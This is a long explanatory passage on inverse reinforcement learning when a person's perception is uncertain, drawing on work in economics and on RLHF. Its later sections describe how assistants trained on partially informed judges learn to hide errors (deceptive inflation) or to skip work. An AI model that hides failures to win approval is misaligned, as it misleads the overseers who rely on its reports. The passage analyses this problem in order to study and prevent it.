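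These methods still assume that a person's way of sensing is fixed, or that she can switch between a few fixed ways. Rawat and Rust describe a newer approach in which she decides how closely to attend. She chooses the probability of each percept in each state to maximize her reward minus a penalty for the information she takes in. Because her reward partly determines her view, the learner estimates the two together.

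At the corner of the wall, the woman in the fog thinks there is a 15% chance that the near kiosk is open, and turning back is worth 5 points. If she knew whether it was open, she would press on when it was and turn back when it wasn't, which is worth 0.15 × 9 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.6 points on average. She should therefore phone the kiosk if the call loses her less than 0.6 points. If walking bothered her twice as much, the answer would be worth 1.2 points, because it can save her 80 metres of walking. A learner that sees her put the phone away without calling has learned something about how much she minds walking, how much she minds phoning, or both.

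## When choices cannot tell what a person saw from what they wanted

Estimating a person's view and reward together works only if the two affect behaviour differently. A simple case in which they don't is a driver correcting her position in a lane. Suppose the car is a distance x from the centre. The driver perceives x plus some sensor noise s, steers against k times what she perceives, and her hands add some action noise a:

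u = −k(x + s) + a

The learner records x and the steering u, but not s or a. For a given x, the term −kx doesn't vary, so all the variation in u comes from the noise. If the two kinds of noise are independent, with variances σ_s² and σ_a², then

Var(u | x) = k²σ_s² + σ_a²

because multiplying a quantity by k multiplies its variance by k². The learner can work out k from her average steering, which is −kx. Suppose it finds that k = 2 and that the variance is 5. It then knows only that 4σ_s² + σ_a² = 5, which is one equation with two unknowns. If both kinds of noise follow bell curves, u does too, and its mean and variance describe it completely. Watching her for longer in the same conditions therefore can't help.

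Fog might help. Suppose it doubles σ_s² without changing how steady her hands are. The table gives the variance that each of three equally good explanations predicts, depending on what she does with k.

| Sensor noise σ_s² | Action noise σ_a² | Clear day, k = 2 | Fog, k = 2 | Fog, k = 1.5 | Fog, k = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

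If she keeps steering with k = 2, the predictions differ and the tie breaks. But a sensible driver who trusts her eyes less will make smaller corrections. The learner can measure the new k, so the tie usually still breaks, but the predictions differ by less. The tie returns at k = 1.41, because k² has halved while σ_s² has doubled, leaving their product unchanged. If the first driver switches to k = 1.5 and the learner assumes k is still 2 without checking, it will estimate her sensor noise at 0.125, an eighth of the true value.

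The tie affects the reward because action noise can indicate how much the driver cares about steering errors. Under the softmax choice rule with β = 1, a driver who loses w points for each squared unit of steering error has action noise of 1/(2w). So the driver in the first row sees imperfectly and has w = 0.5, while the driver in the last row sees perfectly and has w = 0.1. Their steering is identical on a clear day, although the first driver minds errors five times as much as the last.

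Engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s when they modelled people controlling machines by hand. Schmitt and colleagues, whose own fit became unbounded for this reason when drivers looked at the road, credit the analysis to *Identification of a modified optimal control model for the human operator* (Phatak, Weinert and colleagues, 1976). Vanwijk and Kok concluded in *Theoretic aspects of the identification of the parameters* (1977) that no statistics of the operator's inputs and outputs can distinguish the two kinds of noise.

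Noise that varies during the task can act as a built-in version of the fog test. *Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) uses a driving model whose noise grows with the size of the signal, and reports that both the model's costs and its noise levels can be identified. This can only work if sensor noise and action noise grow in different ways. If sensor noise grows with x and action noise with u, which is roughly −kx, the two can rise and fall together.

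### Why simple explanations are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation does not break such ties in a more general version of the problem. Their learner already knows the person's whole policy π, so further observation adds no information. It tries to split π into a reward R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Everything the person fails to see, misjudges or miscalculates belongs to p. A split is possible if p(R) = π.

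Without limits on the planner p, every reward R is compatible with the demonstrator's policy π, because some planner ignores R and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but they combine it with an earlier theorem to show that whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible loss.

Three of the possible splits are especially simple. The last column applies each of them to the woman in the park.

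| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her walk |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, otherwise 0 | She wanted each step for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, otherwise 0 | She hated each step and chose it for that reason |

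Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any split that produces π also gives a way to compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. Each of the three splits in the table needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so all three are about as simple as a split that produces π can be.

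Even if we could exclude these three, we could still reverse any split by putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though "reasonable" has no precise definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split most people would accept is longer than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

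The argument also applies to sight, because a footnote in the paper extends the set-up to POMDPs by including the person's whole history in the state. Even if the learner knew what the woman does in every kind of weather and behind every wall, it still couldn't infer her reward. The fog test seemed to do better because it relied on the assumption that fog affects her eyes but not her hands. A learner that allowed any planner could not assume that.

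How freely the planner can vary matters more. Suppose we are unsure only about what a person sees and what she takes it to mean, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses by the softmax rule. This excludes two of the splits in the table, because someone who wants nothing would choose at random under the softmax rule, and nobody following the rule prefers the worst action. The split in which she wants each step for its own sake remains possible, and it is an extreme form of the full-observability assumption.

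Choices also cannot rule out some reversals of preference. Suppose a woman faces two flasks, labelled "tea" and "coffee", and always takes the tea. She may prefer tea and read the labels correctly, or she may prefer coffee and read each label as the other. As long as she never tastes the drink, she will make the same choices in either case.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help here either. "She sees everything" is a short description of someone's view, while one that includes a map of the walls, a fog model and a probability of missing each object is long. A learner that favours short descriptions will therefore often start out favouring full observability.

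The best reply is that a learner can find out what a person can see without watching her behave. It can compute lines of sight from a map, measure fog with an instrument and test eyesight with a chart. A wall hides the kiosk from the woman whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner also knows the environment, but their argument doesn't require its planners to be consistent with what the person could physically see. With that requirement added, the woman's walk is no longer strong evidence that she prefers the far kiosk, though she may still prefer it.

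This reply is sound, but it covers only part of the planner. Optics limits what a person could have seen, but it doesn't settle whether she noticed an object in plain view. Nor does it help with the flasks, since light from both labels reaches her eyes. To resolve these cases, the learner has to assume something about people, for example that they usually read labels correctly and usually choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some, because they often agree in their judgements of one another.

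A designer has to decide which parts of the planner to assume and which to estimate. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the unknowns into those the designer fixes and those the learner infers. A hospital could fix the goals of treatment and estimate how far a doctor's beliefs depart from what the test results justify. The designer doesn't have to assume perfect rationality, but the learner needs some assumptions about the planner.

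### What economists infer from mistakes

Economists have studied the same problem for decades. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) traces it to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak, who observed that a man may waver between two objects because he can't tell them apart or because he likes them equally. They called the two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and noted that we can't tell which is at work from his choices alone.

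One solution is to record the true state along with each choice. Suppose a learner watches the woman at the corner of the wall on 100 mornings and then checks the till records to see whether the near kiosk was open on each of them.

| Near kiosk | She presses on | She turns back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Closed | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Share of mornings when it was open | 80% | 20% | 50% |

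The learner knows how much she minds walking, but not whether she prefers the far kiosk's coffee. Let v be the number of extra points the far kiosk's coffee is worth to her. With the earlier figures, pressing on is worth 9 if the near kiosk is open and 3 + v if it is closed, since she then has to walk to the far kiosk. Turning back at once is worth 5 + v.

On the mornings when she pressed on, she got 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (3 + v) = 7.8 + 0.2v on average. If she chose well given what she knew, 7.8 + 0.2v must be at least 5 + v, the average she would have got by turning back on all those mornings, so v is at most 3.5. The same comparison for the mornings when she turned back shows that v is at least −4.

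The learner has therefore ruled out the 5-point preference that the full-view learner favoured, without any information about the fog or her eyesight. Whatever she saw, it led her to some belief each morning. The kiosk was open on 80% of the mornings when she pressed on, so if her beliefs are right on average, her average belief on those mornings was 80%. Because the expected value of an action rises linearly with the probability that the kiosk is open, an action that was best under each of her beliefs must also be best under their average.

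Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, call this requirement "no improving action switches". It requires that, for each action the person takes, no other action would have done better if she had taken it on all the same occasions. They prove that a person's choices fit some combination of limited perception and stable wants if and only if some reward satisfies this condition. A linear program can find such a reward.

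The condition excludes some behaviour. Suppose the near kiosk is open on 80 mornings in 100, and the woman presses on half the time whether it is open or closed. The kiosk was then open on 80% of the mornings she pressed on and 80% of the mornings she turned back. At those odds, pressing on is better if v is below 3.5, and turning back is better if v is above 3.5. Only someone exactly indifferent between the two would behave like this, and Caplin and Martin don't accept universal indifference as an explanation.

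The condition can also explain choices that look like a change of preference. In one example, a person faces two equally common layouts and gets a certain prize 90% of the time in one but only 30% of the time in the other. When she takes one of her two actions, she gets the prize 56% of the time, and when she takes the other, she gets it 75% of the time. Both figures are above half, so her choices fit a steady preference for the prize if she perceives the layouts poorly.

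In Caplin and Martin's experiment, participants made many mistakes, but their choices always satisfied the condition. This supports the theory, though one of its main assumptions, that people understand how their percepts relate to the outcomes of their actions, is more likely to hold in a laboratory task with stated odds. A woman who trusts last year's notice about winter closing has wrong beliefs on average, so the shares in the table no longer match what she believes, and the learner would draw the wrong conclusion about v.

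Recording the layouts a person faced makes the test stricter. Caplin and Martin show that a weaker condition remains if the learner records only how often she gets each prize from each set of options. There must be a single reward under which she does better than someone who picks at random in every set. This still excludes a person who usually gets an apple rather than a pear, a pear rather than a plum, and a plum rather than an apple.

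### When attention has a price

People can also choose how much to find out. For this case, *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) adds a condition that compares a person's behaviour across tasks with different rewards.

In their example, one of two equally likely states holds and a man has to say which. Naming the first state correctly always earns him 10 points. Naming the second correctly earns him 20 points in one task and 10 in the other. He is right two-thirds of the time in the 20-point task and three-quarters of the time in the 10-point task, so he earns an average of 10 and 7.5 points, or 17.5 in total. If he had swapped his levels of attention between the tasks, he would have earned 11.25 and 6.67, or 17.9 in total, for the same total effort. His behaviour therefore can't be optimal, however much he dislikes paying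 attention. Optimal behaviour requires that no such swap would help, a condition Caplin and Dean call "no improving attention cycles".

They prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for choices to fit a model in which a person spends effort to get information and then uses it well. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the new condition is a special case of a much older test of whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with one another.

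When choices pass both tests, the learner can put limits on how many points extra attention must earn a person before he makes the effort. Suppose the man had been right three-quarters of the time in the high-reward task and two-thirds of the time in the other. The extra attention earned him 1.25 points in the high-reward task, where he made the effort, and would have earned him 0.83 points in the other, where he didn't. His threshold must therefore lie between 0.83 and 1.25 points. The learner can't narrow this range without watching him in more tasks.

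Caplin and Dean tested their theory by showing people screens of 100 red and blue balls. In the first experiment, 46 participants had to decide whether a screen had 49 red balls or 51, for prizes that ranged from $2 to $30. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be sure of the answer. People learned more when the prizes were larger. A learner that treats a person's view as fixed can therefore go wrong, because what people see may depend partly on what they want.

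Eyesight differs from effort because a person can't improve it in the middle of a walk. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a test of whether a person's possible ways of learning are fixed in advance. Such a person can choose where to direct their attention but can't increase it when the stakes are higher. The man who was more accurate in the high-paying task would fail this test. If the more accurate method was available to him at no extra effort, he should have used it in both tasks.

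### Inferring beliefs without seeing the state

Even when nobody records the true state, a learner can identify a person's private information from how often she chooses each option, if it observes her choices from enough different sets of options. Lu (2016) proves this in *Random Choice and Private Information*.

Suppose the woman in the park has no preference between the kiosks, and that at the corner she chooses between pressing on and buying from a vendor whose coffee is worth t points to her. The value of t varies from day to day with the vendor's price. If she believes the near kiosk is open with probability p, pressing on is worth 3 + 6p. In the first version of the fog example, p was 0.15 when she saw no light and 0.87 when she saw one. She therefore always presses on when t is below 3.9 and never does when t is above 8.2. In between, she presses on only when she sees a light, which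 happens about 42% of the time.

If a wall blocked her view of the window as well, p would be 0.45 every morning, and she would always press on when t was below 5.7 and never when it was above. On clear days she would press on about 45% of the time for every t between 3 and 9. The better she sees, the wider the range of t over which her choices vary from morning to morning. Lu likewise compares how well informed people are by the dispersion of their choices.

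However, the illustration works only because her tastes stay the same. If her liking for coffee changed from day to day, her choices would vary even behind the wall. A supplement to Lu (2016) gives a more general model in which beliefs and tastes vary together. The method also requires a lot of data, because the learner needs to know how often she chooses each option from many different sets while her view stays the same.

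### From economics to inverse reinforcement learning

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the economists' conditions into an IRL method for stopping problems such as the Tiger game. Their learner observes the true state and the final action, but not the percepts or how reliable they are.

To make up for this, the learner watches the same person in several environments. The observation model and the price of each new percept must stay the same, while the penalties for a wrong decision change. Let J(μ, s) be the expected total cost of strategy μ when those penalties are s. If μ_m is the strategy the learner observes in environment m, it looks for penalties s_1, s_2 and so on that satisfy

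J(μ_m, s_m) ≤ J(μ_n, s_m) for every m and n

The inequalities require that, in each environment, the person does at least as well with the strategy she used there as with any strategy she used elsewhere. If no penalties satisfy them, the learner concludes that the person isn't stopping optimally. If some do, it keeps all of them, and this set shrinks as it observes more environments.

The learner only has to check a finite list of inequalities, so it avoids solving the forward problem, which took up most of Choi and Kim's computing time. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare their two conditions with the checks that Choi and Kim make at particular beliefs and against one-step deviations. They can also pick a single estimate from the set, which was up to 95% accurate in a simulated test where an agent had to decide between hypotheses.

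The comparison is weak because it requires the person's view to stay the same. It is no longer valid if fog comes down in one environment, or if the person looks more carefully where mistakes are more serious. The model's penalty for gathering percepts allows her to gather more of them when the stakes are high, but not to make each one sharper.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* explains why these methods return sets of rewards. In the simplest version of the theory, any increasing function of a reward explains the same choices, so a single best estimate has little meaning. The paper's main example is a hostile radar, which could hide its goals by acting less cleverly than it can. People who know that a machine is watching them could do the same.

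### Changing what the person can see

The most direct way to separate what a person saw from what they wanted is to change one and hold the other fixed. In the park, watching the woman on one clear morning gives much stronger evidence about her preference than watching her on a foggy one. If the near kiosk is open and she walks on, the odds shift by about 8 to 1 against her having a 5-point preference for the far kiosk. If she turns back, they shift by about 2,600 to 1 in favour of that preference, compared with 1.1 to 1 in the fog.

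Caplin and Dean cite a study that compared what shoppers bought when the stated price included sales tax with what they bought when it didn't. It found that shoppers were not fully aware of the tax. The researchers could infer this from purchases because the way a shop displays a tax shouldn't change how much a shopper likes the product.

Changing what people can see is easy when the learner can wait for the weather or edit a price label, and hard when someone has to move a wall. On a road, reducing a driver's view on purpose would be dangerous. The method fails when the change affects more than sight. Fog is cold and may make hot coffee more attractive, and drivers steer differently in it, as the example with k showed. Memory is also a problem, because once the woman has seen round the wall, she will still remember what is there after it is put back. A clear view also doesn't guarantee that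 a person sees what is there, since she may be looking at her phone.

### Recording where the person looks

A gaze record helps in that case. In an eye-tracking experiment that Caplin describes, people almost always chose an item they had looked at earlier. An item that a person never looked at is therefore probably not one they considered and rejected.

The reverse inference is weaker because people can look straight at something without noticing it, and can notice things they never look at directly, as the drivers who kept their lane while reading a display apparently did. People also look longer at things they want, so a learner that treats gaze as a pure measure of sight may put part of the reward into the observation model. Eye trackers also need calibration and the person's consent, so they can't be used on most strangers in a park.

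A cheaper substitute is to hide the information until the person asks for it. In experiments with a program called Mouselab, participants have to uncover each item, so the program records what they had a chance to read. Caplin reports that many players in one experiment never uncovered the other players' payoffs. A learner without this record might have concluded that the players had considered those payoffs and didn't care. But uncovering a box takes more effort than a glance, so people may look at less than they would in ordinary life.

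### Watching for searches and second thoughts

Recorded demonstrations often already include searching. If the woman leans round the wall, she evidently doesn't know whether the kiosk is open and thinks finding out may be worth the effort. A double-take is even more informative. If she walks past the kiosk, stops, looks back and returns to buy a coffee, she probably wanted one all along and has only just noticed the window. The learner can then infer roughly when she saw it, which it couldn't do from a path that simply ends at the kiosk.

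Experimenters can produce similar evidence by asking people to make provisional choices while they are still thinking. Caplin points out that this record includes the options people considered and rejected as well as their final choice. In one guessing game, many players changed their answers over three minutes in ways that suggested a growing understanding of the rules. But a large minority kept changing theirs without any clear pattern, so a change of mind is not always a sign of new information.

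The main drawback is that the absence of a search is hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't look may already know the answer, not care about it, or hold a false belief that gives her no reason to check. Searches are also rare where looking is difficult, which is often where the learner most needs to know what a person missed.

### Asking the person

The learner can also ask the woman questions. Her answers about what she saw are easier to check than her answers about what she wanted, because till records show whether the near kiosk was open but not whether she prefers the far one. If she says the near kiosk was closed on a morning when it was open, the learner has good evidence that she turned back without knowing it was open.

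Asking people for probabilities gives more detail. Caplin describes an experiment in which participants reported their beliefs about an investment as its results came in. They became much more pessimistic about it after losses. Without those reports, their behaviour might have looked like a special dislike of losing money, but the experiment produced little evidence of one.

However, beliefs depend partly on desires. People who are more optimistic about shares own more of them. Caplin suggests that wanting to invest may lead to the optimism, rather than the reverse, because people who are keen to invest have more reason to find out that returns have been good.

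Questions are easy to ask, but they interrupt people and can change what the learner is trying to measure. If the learner asks the woman about the near kiosk before she turns back, she learns that it may be worth a look. If it asks her later, it relies on her memory and gives her time to invent a reason. Answers about wants are even less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and conclude that a learner can't simply adopt a person's own account of how rational she is.

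## Human judges and users who see only part of what an AI system does

The people in the earlier examples revealed what they wanted by acting. Companies that train chatbots and coding assistants also rely on people's judgements of a system's work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a judge compares two outputs and picks the one she thinks is better. A learner fits a reward to many such choices, and the company trains the system to score well on that reward. A judge who can't see part of the system's work is in much the same position as the woman at the corner of the wall.

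People who judge or use an AI system often see only part of what it does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read, and that software assistants do some of their work in the background. Even a judge with access to everything may not have time to read it. The paper also cites an earlier case in which people judging a simulated robot hand misinterpreted its movements.

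### How a judge scores a clean log

The *return* G of a run of the system is its total reward. The usual model of a judge comparing two runs is the softmax choice rule, so the probability that she prefers one run depends only on the difference between their returns.

If the human judge sees everything, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run, except for a constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't change which policy is best.

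Lang and colleagues change one part of this model. Their judge sees only a sequence of percepts o, such as the lines of a log. She forms a belief B about which run produced them, and scores the log by the return she expects:

score(o) = Σ_run B(run | o) G(run)

Suppose an assistant installs a program, and a judge values success at 1 and failure at −1. The assistant can show error messages or discard them, so the log is clean after either a success or a hidden failure. When the judge sees a clean log, she believes there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded.

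| What happened | True return | What the log shows | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | No errors | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 |
| Hidden failure | −1 | No errors | 0.8 |
| Reported failure | −1 | An error | −1 |

With β = 2, she prefers the hidden failure to the reported one 97% of the time. A learner that assumes she saw everything infers that a hidden failure is 1.8 points better than a reported one.

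The system then trains on this mistake. Suppose a quick installation works half the time and a careful one works 90% of the time, but the careful one takes longer and so loses 0.3 points whether or not it works. The judge can see how long the installation took, but still assumes a 90% chance that it worked whenever the log is clean.

| What the assistant does | True average return | Judge's average score |
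|---|---|---|
| Installs quickly and shows errors | 0 | −0.1 |
| Installs carefully and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Installs quickly and hides errors | 0 | 0.8 |

Training favours the last row. Once the assistant hides its errors, doing the work properly takes longer without increasing its reward. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward.

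The judge's 90% might have been accurate for an earlier version of the assistant that rarely hid anything. It becomes wrong during training, when half the clean logs come from failures. If she knew exactly how the new version behaved, she would score its clean logs at 0, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that a judge who reasons perfectly and knows the system's policy gives the system the right average score, but they call this case unrealistic.

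### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the run's true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which her score falls short of it. Either error is zero if there is no such gap. In the example, she overestimates a hidden failure by 1.8 points and underestimates a success by 0.2.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both measured against a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and the judge's average score for it are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true average return are both lower, which means the system gives up something of value to improve a judge's low opinion of it. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour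 a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem applies when each state always produces the same percept. Take a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best, and compare it with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

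judge's average score − true average return = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher score and a lower true return, so its score minus its true return is larger. A larger difference requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

In the installation example, the assistant that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 0.9, compared with 0 for the careful one, so it shows deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because its average underestimation error is 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the careful one. This error is lower only because the assistant has fewer successes for the judge to underestimate. The assistant isn't justifying anything, so the formal definition covers more than the behavior in the story about the student.

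A second example from the paper shows that making the judge more trusting or more suspicious may not help. An assistant has to install NumPy, a Python package. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, which the judge finds tedious, or skip the installation, which also leaves no message. Suppose that a success is worth 1, skipping 0 and a failure −1, that one installation in five fails with a visible error, and that a detailed log reduces the value of a success by 0.4. The assistant should install with the default settings, which gives a true average value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

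If the judge believes with probability t that silence means success, she scores silence at t. Installing with the default settings gets an average score of 0.8t − 0.2, which is always lower than the score of t for skipping. A detailed log gets 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 whatever she believes about silence. Training therefore doesn't lead to the right behaviour for any value of t. It leads to long logs if t is below 0.28 and to an assistant that does nothing if t is above 0.28.

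Lang and colleagues ran both of their examples with a simulated judge, varying her trust and the penalties. The trained system switched from one behaviour to another where the theory predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example. These results confirm the calculations but don't show how often real judges have beliefs that cause problems. They also cite two studies from 2024 in which language models developed deceptive behaviour when judges had partial information or limited time.

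### Three values and two equations

A learner that knows the judge can't see everything could put her beliefs into the choice rule. In the installation example, however, even perfect knowledge of her beliefs isn't enough. Her comparisons between clean logs and error logs reveal only that the scores differ by 1.8. If the learner fixes the zero point by setting a reported failure at −1, it has two equations:

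0.9 G(success) + 0.1 G(hidden failure) = 0.8

G(reported failure) = −1

There are three unknown returns, so infinitely many answers fit. The table gives three of them.

| Success | Hidden failure | Reported failure | Score of a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 8 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first row gives the judge's true values, and the second gives what a learner that assumes full observability would infer. Under the values in the third row, the assistant does best by failing on purpose and hiding it. More comparisons can't rule those values out, because a judge who held them and had the same beliefs would make the same choices. Lang and colleagues likewise construct a case in which some of the rewards that fit the judge's choices lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the judge's limited view.

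A change to the returns is invisible if it averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible log. For example, if the judge assigns probability 0.9 to success and 0.1 to hidden failure, lowering the return of success by 1 and raising that of hidden failure by 9 is invisible, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. The *ambiguity* is the set of invisible changes that some reward on states could produce, since the return of a run is the sum of the rewards along it. This set is exactly what remains unknown, so the learner can recover the true returns, up to an added constant, if and only if the set contains only zero.

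The ambiguity in the NumPy example disappears because the example meets the second requirement. The same states appear in several runs, so a change that is invisible in one log shows up in another. The ambiguity remains in the paper's version with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors. The learner can find only an average of the values of these two cases. A reward that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors discarded fits the judge's choices perfectly.

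A second judge can supply the missing equation if she has the same values but different beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is only a 60% chance that a clean log means success, and therefore scores it at 0.2. Then 0.6 G(success) + 0.4 G(hidden failure) = 0.2, and the only returns that satisfy all three equations are 1, −1 and −1. Random noise in what a judge sees can be harmless for a similar reason. Lang and colleagues prove that if noise blurs the states without erasing any difference between them, a Bayesian judge's choices can determine the returns even when the learner doesn't know what she saw.

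They also tested a learner that knew and modelled the simulated judge's beliefs, using two settings of each example. It led to the right policy in three of the four cases, while a learner that assumed full observability led to the wrong policy in all four. One of the three successes was luck, because ambiguity remained according to the theory, so only the successes in the NumPy example were due to the method.

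In practice, a learner would know a judge's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that, as long as there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. These errors can grow as the problem gets closer to being ambiguous. With the two judges above, if the learner thinks the second judge's belief is 59% instead of 60%, it infers a return of −0.94 for a hidden failure, close to the true return of −1. If her belief is really 88%, almost the same as the first judge's, and the learner assumes 87%, it infers −0.4.

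Another option is to inspect some runs fully and judge the rest with less effort. In the installation example, a judge who opens the program and finds that it doesn't work will score the hidden failure correctly. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the judge question the AI system about what it did. This would help only if she could elicit the system's actual knowledge, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

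### What a model of the judge has to include

A judge probably has opinions about a few things that matter to her, such as whether the program works. No judge assigns a probability to every possible run of a computer, which would be infeasible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a general theory of beliefs like the judge's. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check reliably.

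The learner describes each run by a list of features, and each log by the features the judge would expect the run to have after seeing that log. It finds the weights on the expected features that best explain her choices, then applies those weights to each run's actual features. In the installation example, the features could be "worked" and "failed". The expected features are 0.9 worked and 0.1 failed for a clean log, and 0 worked and 1 failed for an error log. This gives two equations for the two unknown weights, so the learner correctly infers that success is worth 1 and failure −1.

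That answer depends on a hidden failure being exactly as bad as a reported one. Suppose the judge minds a hidden failure more, at −3, because she might rely on the program. She then scores a clean log at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The learner with two features fits this score by setting the value of success to 0.78 and keeping the value of a hidden failure at −1. It therefore undervalues good work and fails to capture how much she dislikes having errors hidden from her.

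Lang and Forré introduce *belief model covering* to deal with uncertainty about the right model. A covering model must be rich enough that, whatever the judge values, some set of weights gives both her score for each log and the true return of each run, but it doesn't have to match the way she thinks. The model with two features doesn't cover a judge who minds hidden failures more than reported ones. Adding a feature for "failed and hid it" would fix that but bring back the third unknown. A useful model therefore has to cover the judge's values and beliefs with few enough free weights that her choices can determine the returns.

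Lang and Forré propose taking features from the internal representations of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. Engineers would adapt such a model to imitate the beliefs of a judge who sees only part of a run. The learner could then fit the weights to those imitated beliefs and apply the weights to a representation of the whole run. This is attractive because a large model already has features for many things that people care about.

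The proposal is preliminary, and the adaptation may be difficult because the model must reproduce the judge's mistaken beliefs. A model with extensive knowledge of software might infer from a suspiciously short log that the assistant had discarded the errors. It would then represent a failure where the judge believes the assistant succeeded, and the learner would again misinterpret her score.

### Is the judge really Bayesian?

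Lang and colleagues allow the judge's belief to be any probability distribution, so she can be far too trusting and needn't follow Bayes' rule. Their learner does require that the same log produce the same belief every time and that the judge weigh each possibility in proportion to the probability she assigns it, and real people may not meet either requirement.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that a judge's preferences depend partly on what she believes the AI system is capable of. The paper includes those beliefs in its model of her choices and bounds the error in the final policy. For example, a judge who thinks the assistant is a beginner might give a task with a clean log a 60% chance of having succeeded, then raise her estimate for such tasks to 95% after a week without complaints. A learner that pools her comparisons from the whole week and assumes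 90% throughout would misinterpret most of them.

Confirmation bias makes this harder to correct. If a judge interprets new evidence in favour of what she already thinks, her belief depends on which log she saw first. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) warns that such biases can cause systematic errors when judges supervise models more capable than they are. Its reanalysis of earlier work also casts doubt on some results suggesting that simple methods help people check such models. The judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

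A judge may also score a log without averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose she believes that a clean log means success with 90% probability but gives it a score of 0 because she couldn't verify the result. The learner with two features would wrongly infer from this cautious score that working software is worth only 0.11 to her.

Lang and colleagues accept that people don't calculate expected returns. They call their model of the judge optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. This is a reasonable argument for their warnings about RLHF, since a method that fails with a judge who calculates expected returns is unlikely to be safe with one who doesn't. It gives less support to their remedy, which works only if the model of the judge is nearly right.

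A less ambitious approach is to estimate how far each judgement can be trusted. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the choice rule to account for what annotators know and how well they can judge. A learner could then give little weight to an annotator's choice between two proofs she couldn't follow. But treating errors as random wouldn't solve the clean log problem, because there a careful judge makes the same mistake every time.

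### Changing the display to correct the belief

A machine that controls the screen can change what a person sees, as well as work around their limited view. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that alters a display so that the user forms an accurate belief about the situation. The assistant doesn't need to know what the user wants, because a user who understands the situation can choose for themselves.

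The assistant first works out its own belief b about the state. It then considers each percept õ that it could show, predicts the belief b_H that the user would form from it, and chooses the percept that minimises

D(b, b_H) = Σ_s b(s) log [b(s) / b_H(s | õ)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the assistant is certain of the state, minimising the divergence maximises the probability the user assigns to the true state.

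Suppose a blind man could be in any of four rooms, and an assistant on his phone can name one object at a time. All four rooms have a window, two have a sofa, and one of those two also has a piano. If he is in the room with the piano, hearing "window" leaves his probability for the right room at 25%, while "sofa" raises it to 50% and "piano" to 100%. But if he doesn't know which room has the piano, hearing "piano" doesn't help him, and "sofa" is the better choice. The assistant therefore needs a model of what this particular man would infer from each object it names.

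After each task, the user says what he was trying to do, so the assistant can estimate that model from his past mistakes, as the earlier methods do for people whose goal is known. It can then help with new tasks without knowing their goals.

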